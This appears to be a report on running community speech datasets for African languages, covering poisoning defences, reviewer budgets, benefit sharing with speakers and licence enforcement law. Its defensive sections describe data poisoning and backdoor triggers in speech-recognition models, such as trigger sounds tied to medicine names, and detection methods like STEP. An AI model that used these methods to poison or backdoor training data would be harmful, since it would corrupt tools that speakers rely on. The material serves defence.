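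None of the detectors in the table was tested in an underserved language. The closest evidence is the 2024 study of Malay–Javanese translation data, in which standard filters were often more likely to keep poisoned pairs than clean ones. Research on phishing suggests that false alarms could also rise sharply outside English. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three chatbots on spotting fraudulent emails. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails in English but an average of 24.1% in Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. GPT-4o's rate rose only from 10.0% to 13.7%, so the increase depends heavily on the model. Newer models may well do better, but a steward should measure the false alarm rate in its own language before letting any filter delete data.

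### Human review and minority dialects

Software can mistake unusual speech for tampered speech. Speakers aged sixty and over supplied less than 0.1% of the Pashto clips, so a filter that removes outliers could easily remove many of their recordings. People who stutter, switch between languages or speak a dialect with few speakers face the same risk.

There is better evidence of this for text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automatic filters and found that most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language. Their document counts also show that a list of banned words removed about 8% of all documents from the web corpus C4, but 37% of those that a classifier had identified as African American Language. The second figure is rough because human annotators often disagreed with the classifier, but the gap is large enough to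 matter.

A filter should therefore send suspicious clips to a person who knows the dialect instead of deleting them. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which covers Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, separates hard but valid clips from wrong ones and recommends keeping the hard ones. For example, a noisy recording of rapid Kalenjin mixed with English would be hard but valid, unless it were paired with a transcript of someone else's speech, which would make it wrong.

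Reviewers should hear several clips from one contributor together so they can investigate patterns that a single clip wouldn't reveal, such as a burst of birdsong every time the speaker names a particular medicine. The steward should also compare rejection rates by dialect, age and sex. If reviewers reject 3% of clips in one dialect and 15% in another, a speaker of the second dialect should recheck a sample before the release.

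### Waiting before a release

An attacker who can predict when a snapshot will copy an article needs a bad edit to survive for only a few minutes. One of two remedies Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia was to copy articles in a random order, so that nobody could predict when a given article would be copied. They estimated that spreading the English snapshot randomly over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles from a bad edit that editors undo after two and a half hours, the average time.

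Alternatively, Wikipedia could delay each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. On the English edition, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Both remedies need active editors, so they would do little for the smallest editions. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikipedia adopted either remedy.

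Common Voice's snapshots are predictable too. Common Voice (2025) announced that its December 2025 release would include everything contributed before midnight GMT on 5 December, and that it aimed to publish on 17 December. This predictability is less dangerous than Wikipedia's because a new clip still needs votes to count as validated, but colluding reviewers could approve a batch just before the deadline. The 12-day gap gives staff a chance to notice, and Mozilla does hold data back when it sees a problem. For example, it left English out of that month's spontaneous speech release because of quality issues.

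A small pool can require each clip to wait 30 days after its last vote before it enters a release. Honest contributors lose very little, since a clip that misses one release goes into the next.

### Hashes, fixed snapshots and signatures

Once the steward has settled on the contents, it should freeze them as a numbered and dated snapshot and put any corrections in a new version. Mozilla, for example, named its March 2026 release cv-corpus-25.0-2026-03-09.

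The steward then calculates a *hash* of each file, a short code that a standard formula such as SHA-256 derives from the file's contents. Changing even one letter of a transcript produces a different hash, so a developer who downloads the file can check it by recalculating the hash and comparing it with the published one. But an attacker who has broken into the host can replace both the file and the published hash. To guard against this, the steward digitally signs the list of hashes with a secret key kept away from the host, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

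Carlini and colleagues also proposed hashes as the defence for datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the pictures. The maintainer records a hash of each picture, and the downloader discards any picture that no longer matches. Six of the ten datasets in their study began to publish hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download tool.

However, harmless changes also break the match. Of 3.3 million pictures in one collection, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million of those were identical to the originals. The others had changed in some way, and resizing or re-encoding a picture is enough to break the match. A pool that stores its own recordings avoids this problem.

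A matching hash shows only that the copy is the one the steward released. If someone uploads 200 poisoned clips in March, two careless reviewers approve them in April and the steward signs the release in June, every hash will match and the signature will be valid, because the poison was in the files when the steward signed them. Carlini and colleagues assume that the maintainer is honest. They suggest a public log of what each dataset contains, so that a dishonest or compromised maintainer couldn't secretly give different versions to different people, but the log would not reveal poison that everyone received.

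### Testing a trained model

A steward can fine-tune one small model on the previous release and another on the new one, then compare their errors on a set of test recordings. The recordings should come from trusted speakers of every major dialect and include words where a mistake would do harm, such as the names of medicines. This comparison could expose a crude word swap, but it would miss a backdoor unless a recording happened to contain the trigger.

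*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect triggers in the audio that people send to a finished speech model. The method slightly distorts each clip and, separately, drowns it out with other sound. The model's output for a normal clip should stay the same after the distortion but change when the words are drowned out. For a clip with a trigger, the opposite often happens, because the model is reacting to the trigger instead of the words. Across seven attacks, the method could be set to miss about 4.5% of triggered clips while wrongly flagging about 4.5% of normal ones.

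STEP's tests covered tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as recognising a command or a speaker. A model that transcribes whole sentences is harder to check, and *SpeechGuard* (2026) describes a gap in defences for speech recognition. Repairing a model afterwards can also make it less accurate. In the *GhostWord* experiments on English and Lithuanian, removing the backdoor doubled the word error rate. If a test raises suspicion about one contributor, it is better to retrain without that person's clips and see whether the strange behaviour disappears.

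### A budget for 20 reviewers and 100,000 clips

Suppose a pool has 100,000 clips from 200 contributors and 20 people to review them. Clips in the English part of Common Voice last 5.3 seconds on average, so 12 seconds per vote is a reasonable guess. If each vote is right 95% of the time, the first two reviewers will split on 9.5% of clips. A third vote on each of those brings the total to 209,500.

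Reviewers of English Common Voice have rejected about 14% of the clips they have reached a decision on. The same rate here would leave 86,000 clips. If these included 250 poisoned clips that got past the vote, an automatic filter that matched TraceGuard's results would flag 246 of them, along with about 4,630 clean clips.

| Task | Amount | Time for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two votes per clip, and a third after a split | 209,500 votes | 12 seconds | 698 |
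| Clips with known answers, 200 per reviewer | 4,000 votes | 12 seconds | 13 |
| Close review of clips that the filter flags | 4,877 clips | 2 minutes | 163 |
| Ten clips from each contributor, heard together | 2,000 clips | 1 minute | 33 |
| **Total** | | | **907** |

That is about 45 hours per reviewer, more than three-quarters of it spent on ordinary voting. Only one in 20 flagged clips would be poisoned, so reviewers would have to stay alert through many false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 24% of clean clips, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with non-English emails, close review would take about 697 hours across all reviewers, and each reviewer's total would rise to 72 hours.

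The steward could save time by asking for only one vote on clips from people with a long clean record. Doing this for half the pool would save at least 167 hours, but an attacker who had behaved well for a few months would then face less review. It would be safer to check fewer clips. If each reviewer can spare only 20 hours, the group can check roughly 44,000 clips to the same standard and leave the rest for a later release.

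## Securing a return for the communities that supply the data

AfriVoices-KE paid its speakers about $16 for each validated hour. If it paid that rate for all 3,005 hours, the roughly 4,700 speakers received an average of about $10 each. They can't expect licence fees as well, because the steward's CC BY licence requires users only to give credit. The speakers could still get a good deal if the models trained on their recordings are useful to them, but it would be a bad one if other people made money from the models and the speakers had to pay to use them.

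### How benefit capture works

In the report on NOODL, Tarkowski describes how an open dataset can end up mainly enriching outsiders. It starts with equal access, because CC0 and CC BY give a researcher in Nairobi the files on the same terms as a multinational company.

The company can do more with the files because it has more computing power, money and engineers. Tarkowski cites a study by Besiroglu and colleagues, which found that purely academic teams are increasingly underrepresented in research that needs a lot of computing. The study compared universities with industry, not African organisations with American ones, but a Nairobi start-up is unlikely to be better equipped than a typical Western university. The gap matters less to someone who only adapts an existing model, as one hobbyist did for Dholuo.

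The company then combines the community's recordings with other data, as Meta did when it trained Omnilingual ASR on African Next Voices and speech from many other sources. More speech of the same kind doesn't always help much, but Microsoft's experiment with Kikuyu farming recordings suggests that speech closely matching the intended use can. A bank with thousands of recorded customer calls would have that kind of advantage over a start-up with only the public corpus.

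In the last two steps of Tarkowski's argument, the company reaches the market first, and its product crowds out local ones before their makers can use the shared data. Both steps are plausible, but Tarkowski names no local product that lost its users this way, and Okorie and Omino don't measure a market either. Good evidence would be a local app's user numbers and prices before and after a foreign competitor trained on the same pool.

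Te Hiku Media, however, collected Māori speech in 2018, four years before OpenAI released Whisper, and built a speech recogniser that seems to be more accurate than Whisper. Few communities have the engineers, loyal audience and control of recordings that Te Hiku had, so this example only shows that outside developers don't always build the better model.

The closest thing to a documented case of capture involves text. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, Adjovi, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) prompted commercial chatbots to try to obtain usable Hausa and Fongbe text. They write that such models were trained on communities' data, often without explicit consent. In the conference abstract, they name two of Masakhane's datasets and add that what the models learned "remains accessible only through commercial APIs" (paid online services).

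Some of what companies learn from community data is free to use. For example, anyone can download and run Meta's speech models. It is also hard to tell how much of a chatbot's Hausa comes from Masakhane's datasets and how much comes from ordinary web pages. A company could therefore earn a lot from Hausa speakers but owe only a small share of it to any one pool.

### The case for conditions on use

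Besides arguing that equal terms produce unequal results, Okorie and Omino point out that African communities preserved and curated their languages through historically difficult conditions. A community that kept its language going when schools and governments discouraged it could reasonably expect a share of the proceeds even if no local start-up were crowded out.

Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, is more concerned with why outside firms have become interested. In *Linguistic Diversity*, Chair (2026) recalls that people used to laugh advocates of African-language technology out of the room, and that technology companies cared only about profitable markets. Now those markets are opening up and linguistic diversity is suddenly a popular cause. Her advice is to "follow the money". She wants African companies to help build the products so that speakers do more than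 collect data.

Speakers don't necessarily lose when a company wants them as customers, because it has to build something they will use. But the company has much more reason to support Hausa, with about 80 million speakers, than Fongbe, with about 2 million. Communities with small languages may find no one willing to pay for their data. Chair's organisation works on LINGUA Africa, which Microsoft and Google's charitable arm help to fund, so she evidently thinks that communities can work with such companies on acceptable terms.

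In a November 2025 brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Ife Adebara coined the term "language data flaring" for a different kind of loss. The name refers to the way oil companies burn off natural gas they don't bother to collect. According to *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026), the term covers the neglect, poor digitisation and extreme underuse of existing African language material. Much of this material sits in paper archives or in digital formats that developers can't easily use.

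Marivate thinks this waste compounds exploitation, because communities label data for low pay but lack the infrastructure to use their own languages online. Of the 2,144 African languages he counts, at least 150 have speech recognition, 64 appear in a major test of language models, and 20 have a regional language model. The speech figure may be much too low, because Omnilingual ASR covers more than 1,600 languages worldwide. Even so, the immediate problem for most African languages seems to be that nobody has built the technology, rather than that somebody is keeping the profits from it.

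Tarkowski adds that requiring users to provide a benefit forces them to contact the community, which would otherwise remain an unseen supplier of data. That is an advantage, but a simple request form, like the one for AfriVoices-KE, also lets the steward see who is using the data and places almost no burden on the user.

### The case against them

The contrary view is that speakers benefit from a good service whoever builds it, and that conditions on using the data discourage people from building one. The Center for Global Development reports that speech recognisers get fewer than 5% of words wrong in English and Spanish but 30% to 50% in languages such as Swahili and Tamil. Closing that gap takes labelled data and a lot of computing power. A farmer who can't read would probably care more about whether a phone service understands her than about who owns it.

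African developers have themselves struggled with having to ask permission to use texts. *Knowledge Governance and Just AI* notes that Masakhane had to rely on fair use to build its translation tools from JW300, a collection of translated religious texts. *AI4D -- African Language Program* (2021), a report by the organisers of an earlier programme to build African datasets, says that many publishers in African languages have little or no online presence, which makes it hard to ask them for the rights. The programme had to accept delays or give up on those sources.

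These examples show that permission is hard to get when nobody knows whom to ask. They are weaker evidence against a pool with a named steward, a published price and a contact who responds to requests. Conditions do the most harm when they are vague, as NOODL's benefit clause can be, because developers can't budget for an unknown obligation.

What matters is how much useful work a condition deters. Let *R* be the yearly return it brings to speakers, *V* the yearly value to speakers of everything developers would build if the data were free, and *d* the share of that value lost because of the condition. Speakers come out ahead if:

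*R* > *d* × *V*

Suppose free data would lead to five services, each worth $30,000 a year to the people who speak the language, and a condition on the data's use would raise $20,000 a year for them. The speakers gain overall if the services the condition deters are worth less than about 13% of the $150,000 total. If it deters one of the five, they lose $10,000 a year overall.

Nobody seems to have measured *d* for a language dataset. The Dholuo pools would be a good place to start because they have different licences, but they also differ in size and age, so comparing downloads wouldn't be enough. Until *d* is measured, it makes sense to prefer conditions that benefit speakers a lot at little cost to developers, such as free use of the finished model. A large upfront payment is riskier, especially for a language with few paying customers, where *V* may consist entirely of work by charities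 and hobbyists.

The formula treats speakers as one group, which hides a disagreement. A fee might go to 200 people who made recordings, while a free service would help everyone who speaks the language. The formula also leaves out Okorie and Omino's point about what communities are owed. Someone who accepts that point could reasonably support a condition that makes speakers slightly worse off, although the speakers themselves should make that choice.

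### Forms of return

Stewards want different things in return for their data. E.M. Lewis-Jong, chief executive of Mozilla Data Collective, told Cullen (*Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?*, 2026) that some want large Western laboratories to pay for a commercial licence, some want to know what a company will do with the data, and some would exchange it for free use of the model. NOODL also allows for returns in the form of computing access, training and joint development.

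| Return | Who receives it | How to check delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Licence fee | The steward, and speakers only if it shares the money | Published accounts and a payment message to each speaker |
| Computing access | Local developers and universities | Hours they actually used, not credits the company offered |
| Training | Students and engineers | How many do related work a year later |
| Joint development | A local company or university | A contract on who owns the model, and a record of who did the work |
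| Free service | Speakers with a phone and a connection | Yearly tests by native speakers in each dialect |
| Reinvestment in new data | Future contributors and later users of the corpus | Validated hours added, compared with the money spent |

Computing access is easy to overvalue. LINGUA Africa offers its projects more in computing credits than in cash, but credits can cost a cloud company less than their face value to supply, and they tie recipients to the company's machines. Credits are excellent for a university that has engineers but no computers to train models on, while a community radio station might have no use for them.

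Training and joint development benefit fewer people, but the benefits can last longer. If a local team helps to build a Dholuo recogniser and keeps a copy, it can go on improving the model after the company loses interest. The contract needs to give the team the right to do this, because a company could otherwise hire two local engineers for six months, call the project a partnership and keep everything they made.

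A free service could help the most people, but the company can withdraw it or let it deteriorate. The agreement should specify how long the service will run and how well it must work. For example, a company might promise free Dholuo transcription for five years, with a word error rate below 20% on private test recordings held by the steward, and agree to release the model if it ends the service early. The steward should test each major dialect separately, because the average error rate could be low even if the service fails for many speakers.

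Reinvestment suits a steward that wants the corpus to keep growing. The Nigerian project NaijaVoices offers more than 1,800 hours of speech free for research. Its commercial agreements are meant to send support back to the language communities, according to *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*. Gloria Emezue, the research lead, calls this "data farming" as opposed to mining. The idea is appealing and resembles Esethu's rule that fees must pay for new data. However, the paper gives no amounts, so we can't tell how much support the communities have received.

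Different people in the same project may also need different things. Okorie observes in The IPKat's *Participatory research and joint authorship/production of African datasets* (2024) that the needs of people who help create datasets range from electricity to keyboards and computing power. A steward should ask them what they need before negotiating with a developer. Some may not want a deal. Chair has met families in which younger people wanted to record their language and their elders flatly refused, and she thinks projects must accept a community's refusal.

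### Mozilla's paid datasets

Mozilla Data Collective has built the most visible market for this kind of data. On 30 July 2026, it opened Compensated Datasets, which lets verified organisations offer their data at a price and on licence terms they set. Pangeanic (2026), which sells language data, lists itself, TAUS, Karya, Spotlite, ContentX Labs and YUX Design among the first providers.

The uploader keeps the whole licence fee, and the buyer pays the platform a further 5%, as the Mozilla Foundation (2026) announced in May. Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) reported that the platform would reinvest this charge in itself. The charge is low and easy for both sides to understand. Lewis-Jong told SiliconANGLE that the aim is to encourage transparency and collective bargaining instead of the obscure deals common among data brokers.

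Lewis-Jong also said that communities keep 100% of what they charge, but the money goes to the uploader, which may be a company, a university or a community group. The speakers get a share only if the uploader has agreed to give them one. Mozilla Data Collective's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025), which predate the payment system, require uploaders to treat participants fairly and prevent exploitation, but the clause on fees doesn't mention sharing income with speakers. Lewis-Jong told Cullen that the company has refused profitable work that would have broken its rules on paying data workers. Those rules would help speakers more if the company required each seller to publish what share, if any, the speakers receive.

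Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Use* (2025) also forbid buyers from dealing with uploaders outside the platform to avoid payment, and the uploaders' terms contain a matching ban. A steward that finds a customer through the site therefore can't move the sale elsewhere to save the customer 5%.

Sellers on Mozilla Data Collective have to compete with free data. In April 2026, all 12 datasets displayed on the platform's home page had a Creative Commons, CC0 or NOODL licence. One was Common Voice's Pashto collection, with almost 98 gigabytes of recordings that anyone could use at no charge. Anyone selling Pashto speech would have to offer something this collection lacks, such as recordings of many older speakers. Stewards of smaller languages face less competition from free data, but they also have fewer potential buyers.

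It is too early to say whether the market works. Pangeanic's profile was live the day after the launch, but its first datasets were still in preparation. Cullen's interview, published in September, mentions no completed sale, price or buyer. Private sales may well have happened, since neither side has to announce them, but there is no public case in which a company bought an underserved language's data on the platform and the speakers received some of the money. NaijaVoices and Esethu haven't published any income from commercial licences either. The well-documented payments are wages for recording and transcribing, such as those in Kenya, which speakers receive whether or not anyone buys the data.

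### The Split Sheet

A steward that shares a fee needs a record of who should get what. In 2024, Okorie proposed the African Dataset Creation Split Sheet, based on a form that songwriters use. Everyone who helps to write a song gets the form before recording starts. Once the song is finished, they write down each person's role and percentage share, and sign the form. The shares must add up to 100%. Copies go to the publisher and to the collecting society, which collects and pays out royalties.

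The dataset version records contributors, their roles and their percentages in the same way. It could cover speakers, translators, curators and people who check a model's output. Each community can develop its own customs for dividing the credit, as musicians in different genres do. Okorie points to Masakhane's authorship guidelines as an example to follow, because they recognise data and lived experience alongside code and results.

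The split sheet is useful mainly because the law may give speakers nothing by default. Omino explains in *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* that whoever makes a recording owns its copyright. If several people own a work jointly, Okorie warns that without a split sheet, royalties would probably be divided equally, or one person might take them all.

A music split sheet is neither a copyright agreement nor a licence, and a split sheet for a dataset seems to have the same limit. A speaker listed beside "0.2%" has good evidence of taking part, but no promise of 0.2% of the income. The steward should add a signed contract that says which income it will share, when it will pay and what happens to the share of anyone it can't find. Language data has no equivalent of a collecting society, so the steward has to collect and distribute the money itself.

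Suppose a pool has 200 speakers, 10 transcribers and 20 reviewers, and sells a licence for $20,000. Negotiating a separate percentage with each speaker would be tedious, and few speakers would know how to judge their own. Agreeing on a share for each group and then dividing it within the group is easier.

| Group | Share of the fee | Group total | Each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 speakers | 40% | $8,000 | $40 |
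| 10 transcribers | 20% | $4,000 | $400 |
| 20 reviewers | 10% | $2,000 | $100 |
| The steward, for running costs | 30% | $6,000 | |

Although the speakers have the largest share as a group, each speaker receives the least. That might be fair, since a transcriber may have worked for weeks and a speaker for an afternoon. But people could resent the amounts if they first see them after the sale, so it would be better to agree on them before recording begins.

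### Forty dollars each, or a common fund

On Mozilla's platform, the buyer in this example would pay $21,000, which includes the $20,000 fee and a $1,000 platform charge. Each speaker would receive $40, the same amount AfriVoices-KE paid for two and a half hours of recording. Many people would welcome the money, but it wouldn't change anyone's life, and it depends on a sale that may never happen.

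Each speaker gets *F* × *s* / *n*, where *F* is the fee, *s* the speakers' share and *n* the number of speakers, so the payment falls as the number of speakers rises. The next table applies the same $20,000 fee and 40% share to the speaker counts of real pools, none of which has made such a sale.

| Pool with as many speakers as | Speakers | Payment to each | Fee needed to pay each $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
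| DhoNam | 59 | $136 | $5,900 |
| The example | 200 | $40 | $20,000 |
| AfriVoices-KE | 4,677 | $1.71 | $467,700 |
| Common Voice in English | 99,724 | $0.08 | $9.97 million |

Individual payments therefore make sense for a small pool but quickly become pointless as the pool grows. The cost of delivering them adds to the problem. If finding and paying each speaker takes $5 in staff time and transfer charges, delivering the 200 payments costs $1,000, an eighth of the speakers' money. With 4,677 speakers, the same $5 would be almost three times each person's payment.

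The steward could also divide the fee by accepted hours instead of equally. If 20 of the 200 speakers recorded half of those hours, they would get $200 each and the other 180 would get about $22 each. This rewards effort, but it also gives people a reason to pad their recordings. If the steward has already paid everyone for their hours, equal shares are simpler and probably fairer, because the fee is then a reward for taking part.

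To pay individuals years later, the steward must also either keep a list of their names, which could leak, or rely on private codes, which some people will lose. Either way, the steward needs a deadline, perhaps two years, after which unclaimed money goes to a purpose the speakers chose at the start.

A common fund avoids most of these problems. At the Kenyan rates, the $8,000 could pay for at most about 148 more hours of speaking and transcribing, excluding the cost of recruiters, venues and reviewers. It could also keep a free phone service running or buy recording equipment for a school. People who never made a recording would benefit, which is an advantage if the language belongs to everyone who speaks it. However, a speaker who needs the $40 for food might prefer to receive the money directly.

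The greater danger with a fund is that the people who control it spend it on themselves. If the steward's staff can charge their salaries to it, the speakers may get nothing and never find out, because a wasted fund is harder to notice than a missing $40 payment. The steward should keep the fund in a separate account, publish the fund's spending in the local language and let the speakers vote on the main uses.

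The best arrangement for most pools is probably to pay speakers properly for their time when they record, so that their return doesn't depend on sales, and to put later fees into a fund. The speakers could agree in advance that the steward will pay individuals whenever a sale would bring each of them at least $20 after costs. In the example, each speaker would get $35 after the $5 cost of paying them, so the steward would pay them directly. For a pool the size of AfriVoices-KE, the money from the same sale would go into the fund. The steward has to explain the rule before anyone records. Achieng's consent form told her that she would get no share of companies' product sales, but it didn't mention fees for the recordings themselves, which she should also know about.

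## Detecting and pursuing licence breaches

DhoNam's terms forbid cloning its speakers' voices, but it is unclear how, or whether, its steward would find out if a developer did so. In *Africa's Creative Work Is Training AI. Who Makes the Terms Count?*, Tita (2026) asked Lilian Wanzare, who directs the Maseno centre that holds the corpus, whether any downloader had requested permission for a particular use. Wanzare said people had downloaded it but no one had come back to ask. Downloading is not a breach, and Tita found no sign that anyone had cloned a voice.

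A steward that suspects a licence breach can sue for copyright infringement or breach of contract. A copyright claim works even against someone who never saw the licence, but the steward must own a right in the data, and exceptions such as fair use can defeat the claim. A contract claim can sometimes succeed even where those exceptions apply, but only if the developer accepted the terms. In both cases, the steward has to prove that the developer used this dataset rather than a similar one, and the likely remedy has to be worth the cost of suing.

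### What copyright covers in a speech corpus

A single clip of read speech can involve several copyrights. The sentence belongs to whoever wrote it, so a steward that borrowed sentences from a newspaper can't sue anyone for copying the words. The recording has its own copyright, which many countries give to whoever arranged the recording. That person is harder to identify when speakers record themselves on their own phones, so a steward should have speakers transfer or license their rights in writing. The recording's copyright generally covers only the actual sounds, so a company that hired other people to read the same sentences wouldn't infringe it.

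A word-for-word transcript probably adds no new copyright, because a good transcriber makes as few creative choices as possible. Translations and written descriptions of photographs are a much safer basis for a copyright claim, since two people would rarely word them the same way.

Copyright can also protect the selection and arrangement of a collection, but a pool that accepts every validated clip involves little selection. The EU has a separate right that rewards investment in a database and doesn't require creativity. It normally belongs only to makers based in the EU, so a Kenyan university couldn't rely on it. Rights in the audio itself are therefore usually the best basis for a claim.

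### Where the law already permits training

A licence's conditions bind only people who need its permission. Under CC BY 4.0, a user does "not need to comply" with the licence where a copyright exception covers the use. Attribution, share-alike and non-commercial conditions therefore don't apply to training that the law allows without a licence.

In the United States, the main question is whether training is *fair use*. Courts decide this case by case, based mostly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two judges in California ruled for AI companies that had trained on books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both rulings depended on the evidence in each case. The judge in one of them, *Kadrey v. Meta*, added that similar training would often be illegal if authors had better evidence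 of harm to their market.

In September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's headnotes to train a directly competing legal search engine. Westlaw belongs to Thomson Reuters, and its headnotes are short summaries of points in court opinions. ROSS's contractors used thousands of them to phrase the questions in about 25,000 training memos. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the court that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use, which had a very similar purpose to Westlaw's, wasn't fair. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the court called the use "minimally transformative at best".

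The ruling is most useful to a steward that has its own product. Te Hiku Media runs a Māori speech recogniser, so a company that trained a rival on Te Hiku's recordings would be in much the same position as ROSS. A university that gives its data away would find it harder to show that it had lost a market.

The ruling also has limits. It binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. ROSS's system returned existing passages from court opinions and generated no text of its own, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case. This second limit may matter less for speech recognition, because a system that transcribes speech is arguably closer to ROSS's search engine than to a chatbot.

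Lawyers disagree about how far the reasoning extends. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance argues that the court misapplied copyright law and did a disservice to fair use. In early November, Williams (2026) described the wider question as unsettled in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. That week, Esfandiari (2026) reported in *OpenAI Touts Briefs Backing Fair Use for AI Training* that OpenAI was publicising 20 filings urging a New York court to rule in favour of training.

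EU law has two exceptions for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns and other information. The first lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access, and a contract can't take that right away. The second lets anyone else, including companies, do the same unless the rights holder has reserved the right, which for online material normally means a notice that software can read. A steward that wants to keep European companies from using the second exception should put such a notice on its website and in its files. The research exception may also weaken NOODL's demand for a benefit from a German university, once the university has lawful access to the data.

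The EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule on how these exceptions apply to generative AI. Its first case on the technology, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a Hungarian publisher that accuses Google of training its Gemini models on news articles. The non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the Court not to answer the two questions about training. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), cites the lack of evidence that Google had trained on those articles as one reason. The opinion still discusses the issue, in places only provisionally. It treats training as involving copying but finds no unreasonable prejudice to rights holders, which suggests that the mining exception would cover training.

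The law is less developed in the countries where many of these pools begin.

| Country | Exception closest to training | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Fair dealing for a fixed list of purposes, including scientific research and private use | Whether building a commercial model can count as scientific research |
| Nigeria | Fair dealing for purposes "such as" non-commercial research, under a 2022 act | Whether courts will add commercial training to an open-ended list |
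| South Africa | Fair dealing for research or private study | Whether a bill to introduce fair use, which the president sent to the Constitutional Court in 2024, will become law |
| India | Fair dealing for private use, including research | Whether the government will adopt a 2025 proposal to let developers train on lawfully accessed works in return for royalties |

A university has a better defence than a company in all four countries. But copyright is territorial, so the law that matters most is usually the law where the developer made its copies. If an American laboratory downloads Dholuo recordings to a server in Virginia, a Kenyan steward will probably have to argue about American fair use.

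### Open licences in court

Courts have enforced open licences outside AI. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source software licence can be liable for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. But courts have also read such conditions narrowly. In *Great Minds v. FedEx* (2018), schools had paid FedEx to copy teaching materials that a publisher had released under CC BY-NC-SA. The court held that FedEx could charge for the copying because the schools' own use was non-commercial. A cloud company that trains a model for a university might make the same argument.

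In the closest case about an openly shared AI dataset, a photographer sued the dataset's builder, the German nonprofit LAION. LAION had published a free list of links to billions of captioned images, and the suit concerned a copy it had made of one picture to check the caption. Courts in Hamburg rejected the claim in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025, relying on the copyright exceptions for text and data mining. The rulings help anyone building a pool from public websites, but outside developers can rely on the same exceptions when they copy from the pool.

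In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers who had published code under open-source licences sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over a coding assistant trained on that code, partly because it could reproduce the code without the required credit. In 2024 a judge dismissed the claims about missing copyright notices but let the breach-of-licence claim continue. No court seems to have decided a similar case about a community's speech corpus.

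It is also unclear whether share-alike conditions cover a trained model. CC BY-SA applies them to adapted versions of the data that a user shares, and a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, may not count as an adaptation. In *Drauglis v. Kappa Map Group* (2015), a court held that putting a CC BY-SA photograph on the cover of an atlas didn't oblige the publisher to release the whole atlas under the licence. The argument for covering a speech recogniser seems weaker still, because nobody can play a recording back from it, whereas the photograph was visible on the cover. The argument would be stronger for a model that can reproduce its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts produced the words. A text-to-speech model that imitates one speaker might be similar enough for a steward to try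 the same argument.

Even if weights are an adaptation, a company that keeps them on its own servers and sells access hasn't shared them. Tarkowski recalls that programmers wrote the GNU Affero licence because ordinary share-alike terms didn't apply to companies that ran open-source software without distributing it. CC BY-SA has no clause covering such use. A steward that wants a say over finished models would do better to secure it in a contract that defines "model" to include one offered only as an online service.

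### Getting a downloader to agree

A contract needs agreement, and someone who downloads data anonymously may not have agreed to anything. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge in California ruled that Meta's terms didn't stop a company from collecting public data from Facebook and Instagram while it was logged out. A steward that puts its terms at the bottom of a web page and lets anyone download the files could lose in court for the same reason. Gated access makes agreement much easier to prove, because the steward has a record of who accepted which version of the terms and when.

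A contract can also cover data that copyright doesn't. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the owner of a database protected by neither copyright nor the EU's database right could still limit its use by contract. That could help an African steward that doesn't qualify for the database right. American law is less favourable. In 2024, another judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X over scraped posts, partly because X's terms conflicted with federal copyright law. A steward's contract is therefore safer if it requires more than a promise not to copy, such as a report on which models used the data.

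Mozilla Data Collective requires users to register and accept a dataset's licence before they can download it. Users also promise the platform not to try to identify contributors, and to cooperate with its investigations into unauthorised use. If the platform closes an account for a breach, the user must delete the datasets, subject to their licences. That qualification matters for CC BY data because a CC BY licence is irrevocable for users who follow its conditions.

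Uploaders have to do most of the enforcement themselves. Under the terms for uploaders, Mozilla Data Collective may monitor users but has no duty to, and it is not a party to the licence between the uploader and the user. Uploaders must promptly report suspected breaches to it. They also agree to cover its losses and legal fees from any dispute between them and a user, so a small steward that sued a user could have to pay Mozilla's lawyers as well as its own. These terms date from 2025 and may have changed.

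The platform's newer Request to Access feature, which the Mozilla Foundation announced in May 2026, lets an uploader ask questions before approving a download. The most useful questions are what the organisation's legal name is, whether it will sell the model, and whether a contractor is collecting the data for someone else. ROSS got its headnotes through a contractor and a subcontractor, so an access log might never have shown ROSS's name. On appeal, ROSS didn't contest responsibility for what those two did, but another company might.

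Requiring approval can't stop users from lying about their purpose or finding a copy elsewhere. For a low-risk corpus under CC BY, a simple request form like the one for AfriVoices-KE is probably enough.

### Licences lost along the way

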